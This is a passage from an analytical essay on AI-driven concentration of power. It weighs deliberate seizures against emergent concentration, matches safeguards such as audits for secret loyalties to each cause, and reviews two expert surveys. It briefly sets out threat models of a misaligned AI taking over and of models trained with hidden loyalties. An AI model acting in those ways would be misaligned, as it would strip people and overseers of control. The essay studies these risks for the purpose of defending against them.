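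Pettit's account also requires someone who holds the power. In Lovett's words, "to be dominated is to have a master". If power shifted to a large number of AI systems, people might have no influence even though they had no master. Philosophers such as Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan think that social structures can themselves dominate people. The encyclopedia gives the example of warehouses where algorithms assign the work, cut workers' paid hours and can dismiss them, usually with no way to contest the decision. Pettit's supporters would answer that the employer dominates the workers through the algorithm. That answer is convincing as long as the employer could still switch the algorithm off, but less so if competition would bankrupt any employer who did.

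A rule about position has two other weaknesses. It does not distinguish a company that customers freely chose from a general who seized power. It also depends on what outsiders can see. Reeves was capable of overthrowing the government from the day the armed forces deployed his systems, but everyone else still saw him as the director of a research project.

### Stage

The last rule divides each case by time, on the theory that people often gain power without a plan and then plan to keep it. Stead and Hobbs provide a framework for this by breaking extreme concentration into three parts: an actor acquires power through AI, most people lose theirs, and the new arrangement becomes entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

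The stage rule fits Google best, because Google first won users with a better product and then protected its lead with exclusive contracts. The rule also fits Apex, and it would fit the owners of AI companies if gradual disempowerment made them powerful and they then blocked a tax. It is the only one of the five rules that easily covers an opportunist, whose intentions change along the way.

Some cases follow a different order. OpenAI's founders argued about who would control the company when it still had very little power. The developers of the restricted models deliberately created a gap between chosen defenders and everyone else, then mostly narrowed it. With pricing software and gradual disempowerment, even the entrenchment can be unplanned. The division into stages is still useful, but we have to ask about intent at each stage instead of assuming that it appears only in the last one.

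In the second part of their definition, Stead and Hobbs write that the actor "needs to use the power to disempower a majority of persons", because they hold that power does harm only when somebody exercises it. Read strictly, this requirement excludes purely emergent concentration of power. If people lose influence because companies and governments no longer need their work, the few who end up with power may only have sold software and collected the profits.

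Some of Stead and Hobbs's own examples do not meet the strict requirement. They include a large-scale loss of income from labour, and a society that depends on AI because the alternatives have disappeared. Either could happen without anyone using power against anyone else. Their one-sentence definition is also looser, since it requires only that an actor acquire enough power to disempower most people.

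It would be better to define concentrated power without requiring that anyone use it, and to keep that requirement for judging people. Power that nobody can check is dangerous before anyone uses it, as Pettit argues, but we can only blame people for what they did or failed to do. The definition could keep the requirement if every business decision counted as a use of power, so that a company exercised power over workers whenever it sold a system that replaced them, but the requirement would then exclude almost nothing.

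### Hadshar's two-by-two

Since no rule sorts all eight cases, one might stop trying to sort them. Hadshar leans this way. She has drawn a grid with one axis for who ends up with the power, humans or AI systems, and another for how they get it, by seeking it or through a process that nobody steers. Examples for each box might be:

| | Humans end up with the power | AI systems end up with the power |
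|---|---|---|
| Someone seeks it | Reeves's coup | A misaligned AI system takes over |
| It emerges | A few owners remain in control after everyone else has lost their bargaining power | Institutions run by AI gradually stop responding to any human |

Hadshar treats both distinctions, deliberate versus emergent and sudden versus gradual, as spectrums. She expects most scenarios to contain some power-seeking and some unplanned change, and doubts that drawing a strict line between them will help much. She also sees no obvious reason to think emergent concentration is less bad than deliberate concentration, and would like anyone who disagrees to make the case. But she finds the distinction between deliberate and emergent more informative than the one between sudden and gradual. A leader can carry out a very deliberate power grab over many years, while an unplanned race to build ever more persuasive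 AI could quickly leave most people unable to think clearly.

Her account of checks on power supports her view. Drawing on conversations with another researcher, Nora Ammann, she lists formal checks such as courts and elections, the spread of money and military force among many holders, and softer checks such as access to information. Each can fail with or without a culprit. For example, a president can ignore an election, or technology can change so fast that elections every four years hardly matter. In both cases, people lose the same protection and the remaining checks become easier to remove.

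### What depends on a line

A line can be useful even if Hadshar is right that neither end of the spectrum is worse to live under. Every country that holds elections needs a voting age, for example, even though people grow up gradually.

Blame is the first thing that depends on where we draw the line. If we refuse to separate people who seek control from people who merely take part in a process, we have to treat Reeves as a product of his circumstances or the shopkeeper as a small-scale usurper. Neither is fair. If we excuse Reeves, future plotters would learn that they can excuse themselves by pointing to the arms race that made their plot possible. Blaming the shopkeeper would make almost everyone guilty, so the word "guilty" would lose its force.

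Courts also need a line, because they have to reach a verdict and people need to know in advance what the law forbids. How sharp the line has to be depends on the remedies or penalties the court or regulator can impose. The Digital Markets Act and the Microsoft judgment suggest that imposing a duty to share data requires less proof than breaking up a company. A criminal court would want proof of a guilty mind before sending anyone to prison.

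These lines separate individual acts rather than whole cases. Mehta had to decide whether particular contracts were lawful, not whether Google's dominance was planned. Hadshar's doubts are a convincing objection to calling the whole Apex story a power grab or an accident, but a much less convincing one to asking whether someone trained the council's AI systems to favour Apex. That question has a definite answer, even if outsiders never learn it.

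### Matching safeguards to causes

The most practical reason to draw a line is to help choose safeguards. 80,000 Hours proposes most of the measures below and groups them by type, such as technical work and policy. The table instead sorts them by what they could do against each kind of cause.

| Safeguard | Against a plotter | Against structural causes |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for secret loyalties | Can expose a hidden loyalty before anyone uses it | Can find accidental bias, but do not affect market power |
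| Tighter security inside AI companies | Makes it harder to tamper with a model | May make concentration slightly worse by slowing the spread of AI |
| AI systems trained to follow the law | Could refuse to help with a coup | Little, since most of the steps are legal |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Makes a conspiracy riskier | Little, since there may be no secret to report |
| Redistribution of income from AI | Little, since whoever seizes the state can stop the payments | Gives people an income that does not depend on wages |
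| Shared access to the strongest models | Keeps one group from having them alone | Narrows leads that arise through competition |
| Data centres in more democracies | Makes it harder for one government to control them all | Spreads the ability to run AI |
| Public information about what AI can do and who is using it | Makes suspicious activity easier to notice | Shows where dependence on one supplier is growing |

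The last three serve both purposes. Careful contracts between governments and AI companies would too, and could have kept Apex from becoming the council's only source of advice whether or not anyone there was plotting. Hadshar thinks information about who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much compute, could be especially valuable because it would help against several threats at once. Someone who can't tell which kind of cause is more dangerous should probably start with measures like these.

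Even these measures have to work differently against a plotter. A company that grows by ordinary means may fill in a disclosure form honestly, but a plotter will lie on it, so inspectors need access to the systems themselves. 80,000 Hours also warns that powerful people may remove a safeguard once it becomes inconvenient. A safeguard against plotters therefore has to be hard for them to switch off, while one against structural causes mainly has to apply to all competitors, so that nobody loses business by complying.

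Some safeguards also reduce one danger but can increase another. Strict security keeps a disloyal employee from inserting a secret loyalty, but it also keeps knowledge inside the leading company. 80,000 Hours expects strict security to do more good than harm. Closer government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for an executive to seize power but may make it easier for an official. Choosing between such measures requires judging which danger is greater, and people can't judge that without separating the causes.

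### Two expert surveys

Two large surveys from 2026 might have supplied that view. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

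The experts rated 24 risks, one of which was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". On average, they estimated an 18% chance that this risk would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 25%. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective countermeasures, the average fell to 11%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a harm that is harder to count, such as irreversible authoritarian rule. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included this risk, the second-highest share.

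These figures are the experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. The experts rated only risks they said they knew about, the study did not specify the countermeasures, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry more than their colleagues. Losses of $100 billion are also a much lower threshold than the end of democracy.

The study's category covers any AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups. Reeves's coup and the ordinary growth of a cloud company would both fit, so the 18% can't be divided between them. Saeri and colleagues did draw such a line elsewhere. They put harm that requires a person to use AI as a weapon in one category, and dangerous capabilities that could cause harm through misuse, misalignment or accident in another. They admit the two overlap.

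The experts' written comments tend to favour structural explanations. Saeri and colleagues say that many experts attributed the most persistent risks to economies of scale in compute, self-reinforcing advantages, and feedback between commercial and political power. They conclude that safeguards built into AI models can't remove these causes, which call for measures such as competition policy and labour protections. This finding supports matching safeguards to causes, but it does not show that the experts considered plots less likely.

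The experts held AI developers and governments most responsible for most of the risks, and gave a smaller share to companies that supply compute and data. That smaller share is surprising for power centralisation, since so few companies own the hardware. The study grouped data suppliers with compute suppliers, which may have lowered the rating. It also asked about responsibility as a whole, without separating who could act, who should act and whose action would make the difference. The last is close to the replaceability test.

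The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank, surveyed its own members and those of partner institutes between April and June 2026. Brandt and Segal, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, report 362 responses, more than a third of them incomplete. Respondents estimated how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, on a scale from two or three to dozens. They split almost evenly, with 46% on the side of fewer actors, 54% on the side of more, and only 10% near the middle. Among those aged 35 to 49, 61% expected concentration, compared with 32% of those 65 and older. CFR did not choose a representative sample, and 84% of those who gave a location were in North America.

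The scale measures how many actors can build the best models, not how much power they have over others. Three developers under strict public control would score as concentrated, while thirty that all obeyed one government would score as widely distributed. In a separate question about influence, almost 70% of respondents thought that leading AI laboratories and large technology firms would gain more leverage from AI than any other kind of non-state actor. A shorter summary, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future*, reports this result as a prediction that the laboratories will be the "most powerful" non-state actors, but a group can gain the most leverage without becoming the most powerful.

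CFR's questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, has no question about whether anyone would be seeking control. It lists "regulatory capture by frontier AI firms" and "democratic backsliding" as possible sources of instability, but a firm can capture its regulator through a long campaign or because the regulator has nobody else to ask for advice. More than 60% of respondents thought the number of leading developers would fall if a government nationalised an AI laboratory, and a similar share thought it would fall after a serious accident. Unlike an accident, nationalisation would be deliberate, but the survey recorded only the expected effect of each.

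Neither survey separates planned from unplanned concentration. A future survey could add one question asking experts to divide their estimate among a deliberate seizure of power, a concentration that nobody planned, and an unplanned one that somebody later entrenched. Audits and security would deserve more of the money if most of the 18% came from deliberate seizures, while competition policy and redistribution would deserve more if most of it came from concentration that nobody planned.
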